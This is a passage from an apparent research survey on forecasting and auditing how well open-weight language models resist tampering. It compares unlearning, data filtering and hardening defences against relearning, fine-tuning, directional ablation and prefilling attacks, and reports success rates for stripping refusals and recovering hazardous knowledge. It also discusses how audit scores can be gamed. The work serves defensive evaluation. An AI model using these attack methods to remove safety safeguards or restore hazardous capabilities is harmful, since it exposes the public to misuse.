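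Within the middle group, the size of the shift is a poor predictor of how much knowledge an attack can recover. Direct preference optimisation had the largest shift on hazardous text but lowered accuracy by only 9% of its original value, which left little to recover. RMU had a smaller shift but lowered accuracy by 48%, and the attack restored 27 points. An auditor could learn as much by testing accuracy before and after unlearning.

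The shift on general text is more useful because it separates the collapsed models, which could be mistaken for resistant ones, from the rest. Ordinary capability tests would also have detected the collapse here, since the same models did badly on general questions.

### Barriers and flat regions

Distance ignores the terrain between the two models. Siddiqui and colleagues also examined blends of the original and unlearned weights:

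$$\theta(t) = (1 - t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_u$$

The two models are linearly connected if performance stays high for every $t$ between 0 and 1, and separated by a barrier if it drops in between. A barrier separated the original classifier from the one retrained from scratch, but not from several of the unlearned classifiers that recovered easily. However, a method the team designed to create a barrier moved the weights relatively little and resisted relearning less well than the two methods that increased distance. The team concluded that distance was the more reliable sign of resistance to relearning.

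Barriers were even worse predictors for language models. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues measured them for 42 working TOFU models unlearned with dense methods or forget–retain pruning and found a barrier of zero in all of them, so the least and most resistant methods had the same value. Only four models with selective pruning had nonzero barriers.

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, looked instead for paths between two unlearned versions of the same original model. A path $\phi(t)$ from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ counts as connected if the loss on the retain set never rises above a straight line between the endpoints:

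$$L_r(\phi(t)) \le (1-t)\,L_r(\theta_1) + t\,L_r(\theta_2)$$

The loss on the forget set must never fall below its own line, since a low loss there would mean the knowledge has returned. Paths that meet this condition, whether straight or curved, were common, which suggests that many unlearned models lie in one broad region. Models in the same region can still behave differently. Along one smooth path on MUSE, a benchmark of news and books, forgetting and utility hardly changed, but a measure of privacy leakage ranged from −100 to +100.

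Cheng and Amiri then averaged the weights of the two endpoints and three models along the path between them. When they fine-tuned the averaged model on Wikipedia text, it recovered much less hazardous cybersecurity knowledge than a single unlearned model did. They attribute this to the flatter loss around the averaged model. The result supports a link between flatness and resistance, but it comes from one unlearning method and one topic, and the averaging could have helped in some other way. They also didn't test whether measuring flatness in advance predicts which models will later recover more.

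Cheng and Amiri propose smoothness as a sign of how difficult the unlearning task is. The largest barrier on the path was 10.3 for an easy forget set and 18.5 for a hard one. But it also shrank as models and forget sets grew, from 18.1 for a 1B model forgetting 1% of the biographies to 0.0 for an 8B model forgetting 10%. They report that unlearning went worse in the smoother cases. A smooth path can therefore mean either that the task was easy or that both unlearning attempts failed.

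### Models that never learned the material

Relearning attacks work because unlearning leaves knowledge behind, so one alternative is never to teach the model that knowledge. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, described at the start, are the largest test of this idea for language models. The team used two filters, both of which searched training documents for terms typical of hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training data. The looser one, used for the final phase of training, passed flagged documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Screening took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

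The reported results of the 10,000-step attack are averages of two runs that changed all the weights and two that used LoRA, so they don't show the worst case. Attacks on the models' internal activations were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not when the options were hidden, perhaps because they improved the models' guessing rather than their recall of biology.

Adding circuit breaking largely stopped the filtered models from using hazardous passages placed in their prompts, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Replacing the missing knowledge with false information gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised scores on the hazardous questions, possibly because the models learned the vocabulary even from false biology.

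Ten thousand steps is still not a large obstacle. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data. They experimented on protein language models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained without viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every size, at a cost that rose with size to about $80 for the largest model. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to obtain than the computing, since the creators of WMDP spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and more dangerous material might be harder still to assemble. That obstacle depends on what data attackers can get, which can't be determined by measuring the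 model.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make it harder to teach filtered models the material that had been filtered out. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, removed the most medical fifth of the training text, and trained models from scratch on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker had to train the model on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives these counts in millions.

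| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering single tokens | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20 in the largest model, with little harm to general ability. The attack still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the number used to train that model. The advantage also varied by test, and on medical questions the suppressed models were no better protected after a longer attack than models with single-token filtering.

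Filtering alone withstood only 100,000 tokens here, compared with about 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The models and topics differ, but the difference in what was measured probably matters more. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, well before it learns enough facts to answer hard questions. A forecast calibrated on one measure could be off by a factor of thousands on the other.

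An auditor of a filtered model also has no earlier version to subtract, because the developer made no edit. That comparison is what makes unlearning attractive to forecast. Subtracting a model trained on unfiltered data would not help, because two models trained separately on different data will differ in nearly all their weights for reasons unrelated to the missing topic. O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers have hardly begun to study how deep ignorance differs internally from shallow ignorance. For now, the best way to tell them apart is a brief fine-tuning run on harmless text, like the one that defeated circuit breaking, but that run is itself a relearning attack, although it takes little compute.

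## Auditing models trained to resist tampering

In addition to ordinary safety training, some developers train a model specifically to resist tampering, which is called hardening. Most hardening methods change something inside the model, such as its activations on harmful text or the way it responds to further training. An auditor who measures the same property may get an excellent reading from a hardened model even if its safeguards are no harder to remove. TamperBench found that hardening mostly failed against malicious attacks, and retests of individual methods help explain why.

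### What each method changes

Tampering attack resistance (TAR), the best-known method, simulates attacks during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has a safeguard. At each step they fine-tune a copy of it for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measure how unsafe the copy has become. They then adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The objective is

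$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}} \bigl[ L_{\mathrm{TR}}(a(\theta)) \bigr] + \lambda_{r}\, L_{r}(\theta)$$

Here $a(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack $a$, drawn from a set $\mathcal{A}$. $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is high when the attacked copy is unsafe. $L_r$ is high when the model gets worse at predicting harmless text or its activations on that text change. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between the two losses. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of a whole attack may be infeasible, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed amount added to the weights and applies the correction computed for the attacked copy directly to the original.

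The choice of $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ made a large difference. Training the model to maximise the attacker's prediction error made that error explode in the first few steps of an attack, but it stayed low afterward. Training the model to be uncertain about hazardous text worked better, and eventually obstructed the simulated attacks from start to finish. So TAR mainly changes the gradients that an attacker's training would follow. An auditor could measure those gradients without updating any weights.

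Representation noising, or RepNoise, changes the activations on harmful text. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, minimise a loss with three parts:

$$L = \ell_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, \ell_{\text{harmful}}$$

The terms $\ell_{\text{harmless}}$ and $\ell_{\text{harmful}}$ are the model's prediction errors on harmless and harmful text, so training keeps $\ell_{\text{harmless}}$ low and raises $\ell_{\text{harmful}}$. The middle term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. In the team's own tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, six attacks with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples raised a harmfulness score to between 0.47 and 0.74 without the defence, and to at most 0.13 with it.

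Rosati and colleagues also found that RepNoise altered the weights fairly evenly across the layers, whereas a version without the noise term mostly altered the last layers. RepNoise made probes less accurate at telling harmful text from harmless text. Freezing the first ten or so layers during hardening left the model with no protection, but freezing the last dozen made almost no difference. They conclude that the defence works because it removes information about harm throughout the model.

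Circuit breakers also act on activations. According to *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), the method changes the direction of a model's activations when the model begins to produce harmful text. The activations often become much longer too, although the training doesn't aim for this. The paper concludes that one can detect a triggered circuit breaker by looking inside the model. This would let an auditor confirm that the defence is present, but not that it is hard to remove.

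*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) introduced SEAM, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain that it trains the gradients on harmful and harmless text, $g_h$ and $g_b$, to point in opposite directions. If an attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the loss on harmful text, the loss on harmless text changes by about

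$$-\eta\, (g_h \cdot g_b) = -\eta\, \lVert g_h \rVert\, \lVert g_b \rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. With gradients of length 1 and a step of 0.1, a cosine of zero leaves the harmless loss unchanged, and a cosine of −1 raises it by 0.1. The cosine is easy to measure before release. But it only describes what happens to an attacker who follows the gradient.

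Other methods defend against directional ablation. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) attributes the weakness of ordinary refusals to their being short and uniform, and trains models on longer ones. After this training, three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests when ablated. Ablation also did more damage in some cases, lowering the Llama 2 model's MMLU score from 46.4% to 41.8%, though the score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model hardly changed. Young describes an earlier defence that trains a model while its refusal direction is under attack, which cut the success rate of ablation on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. Young also warns that such defences may become less useful if attackers switch to methods that don't estimate a direction, such as the optimisation-based edits described earlier.

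*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) tries to hide the refusal direction instead. The method replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random stand-ins and adjusts later weights to respond to them, so the model should behave as before. After ablation, the defended Llama-3-8B scored 2.16 points higher on refusal than the undefended model, and Gemma-2-9B scored 14.70 points higher. But Gemma's rate of harmful output stayed about the same, so the extra refusals may mostly have replaced answers that weren't harmful.

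### Repeating the developers' attacks

The claims about TAR became weaker between versions of the paper. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (August 2024) wrote in their abstract that TAR withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and in the text that it withstood up to 5,000. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, they claimed hundreds of steps, and most of their attacks lasted 500.

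TAR also failed in its developers' own tests by the worst-case standard that applies to open weights. After 26 attacks on the version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened against biological misuse, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions averaged 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. But six of the attacks raised accuracy above 50%, and the strongest raised it to 68%. TAR also lowered accuracy on harmless subjects by an average of 10.6 points across three versions of the model.

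Tamirisa and colleagues tested refusal separately, with five fine-tuning attacks. After the attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR, 72.5% against the undefended Llama model, and 84.8% against the same Llama model with circuit breakers.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested RepNoise and TAR on the models their developers had released. For RepNoise, they used the original code, data and attack settings, changing only the order of the training examples in each of five runs. At two of the three attack strengths, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. For TAR, they repeated three attacks, two of which the developers had reported as complete failures and one as a partial success. They ran each attack five times, and the best run of each brought accuracy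 on the biology questions above 60%.

The developers' figures lay within the range that the retest found, so they were accurate but came from attacks with very uneven results. If a single run has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^5 = 0.83$$

An attacker who can repeat the run will do so. A forecast of the average run would therefore overestimate how well such a model resists tampering.

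The retest also cast doubt on whether hardening had removed anything. Fine-tuning RepNoise on just 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers, although Rosati and colleagues had reported that the defence mitigated such attacks. TAR recovered most of its biology knowledge after training on text it was meant to retain. The first TAR model the developers released revealed some of this knowledge without any attack. Its accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later release fixed this but was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

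These results weaken the case for treating low probe accuracy as evidence that a model has lost information. Rosati and colleagues drew that conclusion about RepNoise because its probe accuracy was lower and stayed low after harmful fine-tuning. Their probe readings come from an earlier version of the model, so they may not describe the released one exactly. A linear probe only detects information that a single direction can separate, but the rest of the model can use information in more complicated forms. Training on 100 harmless examples would hardly be enough to teach the model about harm again.

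Qi and colleagues also found a likely reason why TAR resists some attacks. When they fine-tuned the released model, the gradients were extremely large at the start and the loss spiked. They suspect the resulting jump in the weights damages the model before it can relearn anything. An attack that avoided this early instability recovered most of the knowledge. TAR's developers had seen a similar early explosion with their first choice of loss, and their final choice overcame it only in the simulated attacks.

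Gradient size is hard for an auditor to interpret. Large gradients usually mean that small changes to the weights have large effects, which would suggest a fragile model. In TAR, however, large gradients obstructed some attackers but did not protect against others who used the same data.

### Attacks that need no training

Kuo and colleagues examined two attacks that take little compute and that hardening against fine-tuning doesn't address. One is directional ablation, applied to the weights, and the other is prefilling, which makes the model continue from the start of a compliant answer. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from three public test sets that succeeded against versions of Llama 3.1 8B before and after ablation.

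| Test set | Undefended, before | After | SEAM, before | After | TAR, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 | 85 | 2 | 73 | 5 | 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 | 97 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 | 97 | 1 | 93 | 29 | 33 |

The team summarises the effect across all the models they tested as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, although TAR started at 29% on HarmBench. Prefilling alone had a much weaker effect on these 8-billion-parameter models, raising SEAM's figure to no more than 10%.

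These are success rates for a persistent attacker. The team tried 96 variants of the edit and counted the attack on a request as successful if any variant worked. With one variant chosen in advance, the attack on SEAM succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests, but only 8% of HarmBench requests. With ten variants, it succeeded on at least 70% of the requests in each set.

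TAR's apparent advantage is less certain. The main results give a success rate of 33% on HarmBench, but another table in the paper gives 77% for what it describes as the same search. On a separate set of BeaverTails requests with a different judge, ablation succeeded 83% of the time, compared with the 26% reported above. As in TamperBench, TAR also made the model much less capable, which may explain some of its failures to give harmful answers. Its MMLU score was 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model and 63.0% for SEAM.

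In response, Kuo and colleagues developed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It resembles TAR, but the simulated attack is directional ablation. At regular intervals during training, the method finds the layer where ablation does the most damage and updates the weights to make the ablated model worse at producing harmful text. The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after each attack on Llama 3.1 8B, as scored by the second judge.

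| Hardening | Fine-tuning | Directional ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART reduced the success rate of ablation by 34 points but had no effect on that of fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave some protection against both, but two thirds of requests still succeeded after ablation. ART also made a small Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

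*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports the same weakness in other models. It tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model with safety built into its pretraining, a Llama 3.2 1B model with a self-destructive safeguard, and Qwen3.5-9B. Manipulating prompts and removing refusal from the activations each substantially increased harmful answers. The paper recommends testing attacks on prompts, activations and weights before release, instead of treating resistance to fine-tuning as resistance to all tampering.

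### Protecting the layers where refusal was found

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the idea of finding the layers on which refusal depends and protecting them. The team includes some of the researchers who proposed the Geometric Fragility Score. They fine-tuned six chat models from four families on between 5 and 100 harmful examples, with three runs for each amount.

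They first checked whether the attacked models still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. Probes fitted to the original models and applied unchanged to the attacked models after 100 examples had an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995. However, a classifier that only counted words in the prompts reached about 0.84. Probes fitted to three base models without any safety training reached 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the corresponding chat models. As in Llorente-Saguer's models, most of the separation was there before any safety training.

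The team drew both groups of prompts from one dataset, because word counts alone separate AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992.

The probes' scores also shifted in a way the AUROC doesn't measure. Their order stayed mostly intact, but all of them moved, so the original cutoff no longer worked. In 49 of 72 measurements it classified at most 60% of prompts correctly, when guessing would get 50%. Resetting the cutoff with harmless prompts recovered part of the accuracy, which could help someone monitoring the model but doesn't make the model refuse.

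To find where refusal broke down, Lee and colleagues copied the original model's activations at one layer into the attacked model, for every token. Copying had almost no effect below a certain depth, but above it refusal returned abruptly. In the main Llama 3.1 8B experiment, this change came at layer 15 of 32. They then repeated the attack with all layers up to about this depth frozen, so the attacker could train only the later ones. The table gives percentages after 100 harmful examples, as ranges over three runs. A separate judge model decided which answers were unsafe.

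| Model | Layers frozen | Refused before attack | Refused after attack with freezing | Unsafe after attack, no freezing | Unsafe after attack with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 16 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 |
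| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 |

Explicit refusals disappeared from all six models despite the freezing defence, but freezing did reduce unsafe answers, noticeably in OLMo-2-13B. About 30% of the frozen models' answers were neither refusals nor unsafe, and many of these restated the request and remarked that it was illegal or unethical.

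When the team searched the frozen Llama model again, the damage had moved to layers 27 and 28. In the other five models it also appeared above the frozen layers, usually a few layers higher. Freezing nearly everything helped only the two OLMo models, which kept 33% to 96% of their refusals when the attacker could train only the last one or two layers.

Freezing worked much better against attacks that used few harmful examples. After an attack with five examples, the Llama model refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests, compared with at most 5% without freezing. The protection held at ten examples but failed by 25. At 25 examples, OLMo-2-7B was well protected, and Tulu and Qwen were partly protected. The team could not judge the effect on the remaining two models, because either the attack failed without any defence or freezing other layers worked about as well.

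When 5% of the training data was harmful, the frozen Llama model kept a refusal rate of 74% to 92% and still learned its task. When 15% was harmful, the refusal rate fell to 8% to 14%. Freezing could help a company whose customers accidentally include a few harmful examples in their training data, but, like Safe LoRA, it can't stop someone who downloads the weights.

The team also tried to repair attacked models by removing the two largest directions of the weight update. This brought refusal back to between 76% and 100% on four models after short attacks that changed only the attention layers. On Llama, ordinary changes to the attack weakened the repair. It recovered 99% of the original refusal at first, 74% when the attack covered more of the weights, and 35% when training lasted longer. It recovered nothing against an attacker who knew about the repair and spread the update over more directions.

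A detector was meant to warn when the repair would fail. It estimated how many directions the update was spread across, and the team calibrated it on 75 harmless fine-tunes to wrongly flag about 5% of them. It flagged only 3 of 14 failures. All three were runs by the attacker who spread the update across nearly all 16 available directions, which made it look unlike any harmless fine-tune. The detector was designed around this unusual kind of attack, and it missed the other 11 failures, ten from ordinary attacks and one from another attacker who knew about the repair.

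Lee and colleagues propose five checks for anyone who wants to base a defence on the place where refusal was found:

1. Tell the attacker about the defence. Freezing and repair both ended with no refusals against informed attackers.
2. Report the range of attacks over which the defence works. On Llama, freezing held at five harmful examples and failed by a hundred.
3. Test harmless requests as well. One repair made a model refuse 98% of harmful requests, but also 66% of harmless ones.
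4. Compare the defence with a simpler change of the same size. A repair modelled on Safe LoRA did no better against informed attackers than shrinking the whole update.
5. Give the defender a measurement that warns of failure. The detector missed 11 of the 14 failures.

The frozen Llama model also shows how an audit of one region can mislead. After the attack, its first 18 layers were identical to the original's, so any score computed from them would have been unchanged, even though the model refused almost nothing. Reading every layer would reveal this change, but only after the attack. Before release, an auditor would have to know which later layers an attacker could use instead, and the depth at which refusal returned did not show this.

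### When developers train for the score

Hardening can also change a score without changing resistance by the same amount. Suppose that a score $S$ is the sum of true resistance $R$ and something unrelated, $G$, which varies independently between models. If resistance has a variance of 1, the correlation between score and resistance is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \mathrm{Var}(G)}}$$

Among ordinary models, $G$ might have a variance of 0.25, which gives a correlation of 0.89. If some developers then train their models to score well, and $G$ is easier to raise than $R$, the variance of $G$ could grow to 4. The correlation would then fall to 0.45, even though the formula for the score is the same. A score calibrated on ordinary models may therefore fail on hardened ones, which are the models developers would most like to forecast.

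Several hardening methods change quantities that an auditor might measure. Brugere and colleagues train models to make the refusal direction inseparable, and Truong's aliases are meant to stop anyone from extracting it. RepNoise lowers probe accuracy. Forget–retain pruning uses the same importance scores as FRAG, so its high FRAG values partly result from its design. In each case the measurement could reflect real resistance, but the auditor can't assume so, because the hardening would have changed it even without making the model more resistant.

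Results from hardened models also leave it unclear whether clean separation is a good or a bad sign. Kuo and colleagues compared undefended, SEAM and TAR models after ablation. Harmful and harmless prompts were most clearly separated in TAR, where ablation was least successful, and least clearly separated in the undefended model, where it was most successful. They infer that a strong safeguard needs to distinguish clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. RepNoise and INSEP are based on roughly the opposite idea. The comparison is weak evidence, because with three models the two rankings would match by chance one time in six, and the team judged separation by eye from activations recorded after the attack. An auditor would prefer RepNoise to TAR if they took low separability as a good sign, and TAR if they took it as a bad one, although Qi and colleagues broke both.

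Some measurements may be hard to game. In the detector experiment, Lee and colleagues varied, over a roughly 300-fold range, how strongly the informed attacker spread the update. The attacker's updates always scored at least 0.804 on the detector, while the highest score for any harmless fine-tune was 0.554, so the attacker could not defeat the repair in this way and still look harmless. A good audit score would need to be similarly hard to game, so that a developer could not improve it without making the model harder to attack. Researchers could test this directly by training models to do well on a published score, such as the Geometric Fragility Score, and then attacking them by several routes.

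Until someone runs such tests, an auditor of a hardened model should find out what the training optimised and give little weight to scores that measure the same thing. Knowing the training objective can also help the auditor decide where to look for weaknesses. Qi and colleagues examined how TAR worked and found that it relied on early instability, and SEAM's objective shows that it can only work against attackers who use gradients.

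### What partial resistance is worth

The developers of these methods don't need them to be unbreakable. Rosati and colleagues call a defence viable if an attacker would need more training steps than their budget allows. Tamirisa and colleagues also assume an attacker with limited compute, and argue that their results show progress is possible and that developers can patch specific weaknesses. Qi and colleagues accept that such safeguards may make an attack harder in some cases. They object to broad claims, and suggest that developers follow the makers of safes, whose TL-15 rating means only that a safe has withstood an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

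A rating like this would suit hardened models, but it would have to specify the kinds of attack as well as the budget. If hardening raises the number of fine-tuning steps an attacker needs from ten to 500 but leaves ablation easy, the attacker can use ablation instead, and the model may be no harder to attack overall. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that attackers may have a capable AI model to help with the engineering. Tamper resistance would then largely depend on how much more they have to pay.

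People who weaken safeguards by accident aren't looking for the easiest way to remove them. For these people, a defence against one common kind of fine-tuning is useful even if other methods would still remove the safeguards, provided that it holds when the model is fine-tuned on harmless data. RepNoise did not hold in the retest, where 100 harmless examples were enough to undo it.

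## Checking whether a forecast works on models it has not seen

Researchers often test a score on the same few models they used to develop it. An auditor needs a score that works on the next release, which its developer may have trained in an unfamiliar way. To test this, the auditor has to predict attack results that nobody has seen yet, then check whether a simpler guess would have been just as accurate.

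### Fixing the rules in advance

For their Geometric Fragility Score, Lee, Lee and colleagues considered eight values for one setting, four ways of weighting the layers, three token positions and two prompt formats. Combining these choices in every possible way would give 192 versions of the score. A score with no predictive value would rank three models correctly by chance one time in six, so on average 32 of 192 such versions would do so. Someone who picked a version after seeing the attack results could easily find one that looked impressive.

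The team chose the one setting by how well it separated held-out prompts, without looking at any attack, which was the right way to do it. The other choices still matter. Weighting all layers equally instead of favouring later ones noticeably changed the ranking of eight models (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69). Before anyone attacks the test models, an auditor should therefore write down the exact formula, the prompts, and whether a high score means strong or weak resistance.

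Evaluators should also fix the types of attack, the budget for each, the permitted loss of utility and the number of repeats. If they leave the budget open, they can report whichever one makes the score look best.

The auditor should hold back whole model families and, where possible, whole training methods, rather than a random share of the models. With a random split, the development set could contain a Llama model with one defence and the test set the same Llama with another, and the score may succeed because of what the two have in common.

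Another check doesn't need new models. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, requires that a harmless change, such as storing the weights at lower precision, not reverse a metric's result. A geometric score should pass the same test.

The second check uses Rosati and colleagues' rewriting of a model's attention weights, which changed how many updates an attack needed but not the model's outputs. The rewriting also leaves the activations between layers unchanged, so a score computed from those activations would not reflect the change in updates needed. Rosati and colleagues also prove that if a quantity stays the same under such rewriting, any minimum number of updates it guarantees can't exceed the number needed to attack the most easily attacked version. Attackers can easily rewrite a model this way, so the set of attacks should include some that begin with the rewriting.

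### How many models a test needs

A random guess at the full order of four models is right one time in 24, and for five models one time in 120. Correctly predicting the order of five models would be decent evidence that the forecast works, if their results differ by more than the noise.

With larger samples, researchers usually report a rank correlation $r$. An approximate 95% interval for $n$ independent models is

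$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1.06}{n-3}}\right)$$

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues reported the largest such test of a score meant to forecast recovery. Across 30 unlearned models, the correlation between FRAG and recovery was 0.78, ignoring the sign. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.58 to 0.89. But they came from five unlearning methods, three sizes of forget set and two base models. If the three sizes are repeats of the same experiment, there are only ten independent cases, and the interval widens to between 0.28 and 0.95. If the two base models are repeats as well, only five cases remain and the interval includes zero. The effective number of independent cases is somewhere between five and 30, and the correlation of 0.78 may itself be too high, given the discrepancies described earlier.

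A narrow range of outcomes weakens a correlation even when the score is just as informative. Suppose a score has a correlation of $r$ with tamper resistance across a varied set of models. In a group whose outcomes have only $k$ times the original standard deviation, the correlation falls to about

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}}$$

The last column of the table gives the number of independent models at which the 95% interval around that correlation would just exclude zero.

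| Spread of outcomes | Correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.80 | 7 |
| Half | 0.55 | 14 |
| A quarter | 0.32 | 41 |

This is a practical problem for tests of refusal because undefended models of similar size have such similar results in TamperBench. Testers can spread the results out by using a weaker attack or by measuring the effort an attack takes. They should not do so by adding obviously different models, such as broken ones or ones with no safeguards. That would raise the correlation, but only because the score would separate models that any ordinary test could also separate.

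### Comparing the score with simpler guesses

Every developer measures the initial refusal rate, so it is the most obvious alternative to a geometric predictor. Their predictions can be hard to tell apart. Peng and colleagues' VISAGE ranking of four models differs from their ranking by initial refusal rate only in the order of Llama 3 and Llama 2, which answered two and one of 520 harmful requests, respectively. Fine-tuning both Llama models would have tested which order better predicts resistance to tampering, but the team fine-tuned only one of them.

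Testers can also compare models with nearly the same initial refusal rate, so that this rate explains little of the difference in tamper resistance, and see whether a geometric score still ranks them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses similar matching to compare two unlearning methods. It saves a version of the model after every pass through the data, attacks each version, and compares versions that had nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten material before the attack. Models trained with the proposed method still recovered less of that material.

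Model size is another rival predictor, since small models give vaguer harmful answers. A third is the same score computed on the base model. Base models without safety training already separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as chat models do, so a chat model's score may mostly reflect its base model.

Internal measurements aren't necessarily better than testing the model's answers. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) compared 20 ways of detecting whether a small Llama model still retained material it was supposed to have forgotten. The paper's own method copies the unlearned model's activations into the original model, one layer at a time, and checks whether the original can still predict the forgotten answer. The score runs from 0 (the knowledge is intact) to 1 (the model retains no more than one that never saw the material).

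The team tested whether each measure could tell 30 models that had seen the material from 30 that had not. Their method had an AUROC of 0.971. Extraction strength, which uses only the model's output, scored 0.891, higher than a measure based on Fisher information (0.712) and one that compares the overall arrangement of activations in two models (0.648).

They also retrained 150 unlearned models, made by eight methods, on the forgotten material and checked whether each measure changed as it would in a model that had never seen the material. This tests whether the measure is stable, but not whether a low value before the attack predicts more recovery. The test also requires a model trained without the forgotten material, which developers don't have for hazardous knowledge.

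The next table lists the main scores proposed so far. The last column gives the rival that each one beat at its stated task.

| Score | What it measures | Before the attack? | Models | Outcome | Rival beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Lee and colleagues' fragility score | Separation of harmful and harmless prompts | Yes | 7 | Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning | None |
| Huang and colleagues' Cleave | How cleanly refusal separates from ordinary answers | Before a second edit | 5 | Gain from the second edit | None |
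| Cao and colleagues' retention | Separation kept during fine-tuning | No | 138 versions of 8 models | Rise in harmful answers | Same measure for request length |
| Ponkshe and colleagues' energy-kept ratio | Share of an update in alignment directions | No | 5 | Harmful or useful training | None |
| Peng and colleagues' VISAGE | Refusal under random weight changes | Yes | 2 | Harmful answers after harmful fine-tuning | None |
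| Springer and colleagues' overlap score | Update in directions where safety is sensitive | No | 2, each on 7 datasets | Harmfulness after fine-tuning | None |
| Siddiqui and colleagues' weight distance | How far unlearning moved the weights | Yes | 30, in a later test | Recovered text | Barriers, in image classifiers |
| Chen, Hsieh and colleagues' FRAG | Which weights unlearning changed | Yes | 30 | Recovered text | Weight distance |
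| Ataee and Triantafillou's Fisher shift | Change in sensitivity after unlearning | Yes | 11 | Recovered accuracy | None |
| Lee, Kim and Jo's depth score | Forgotten answers readable from activations | Yes | 150 | Detection of knowledge and stability, not recovery | 19 other measures |

For refusal, the scores available before an attack have been tested on at most seven models. The larger studies either concern unlearning or take their measurements after fine-tuning has begun. No score in the table has predicted the outcome of a larger attack better than the initial refusal rate or a short attack.

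### Using a small attack to forecast a large one

A short fine-tuning run is the strongest alternative to a geometric score because it shows directly how a model responds to training, which the score estimates only indirectly. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a large study of how well the result of one attack predicts the result of another.

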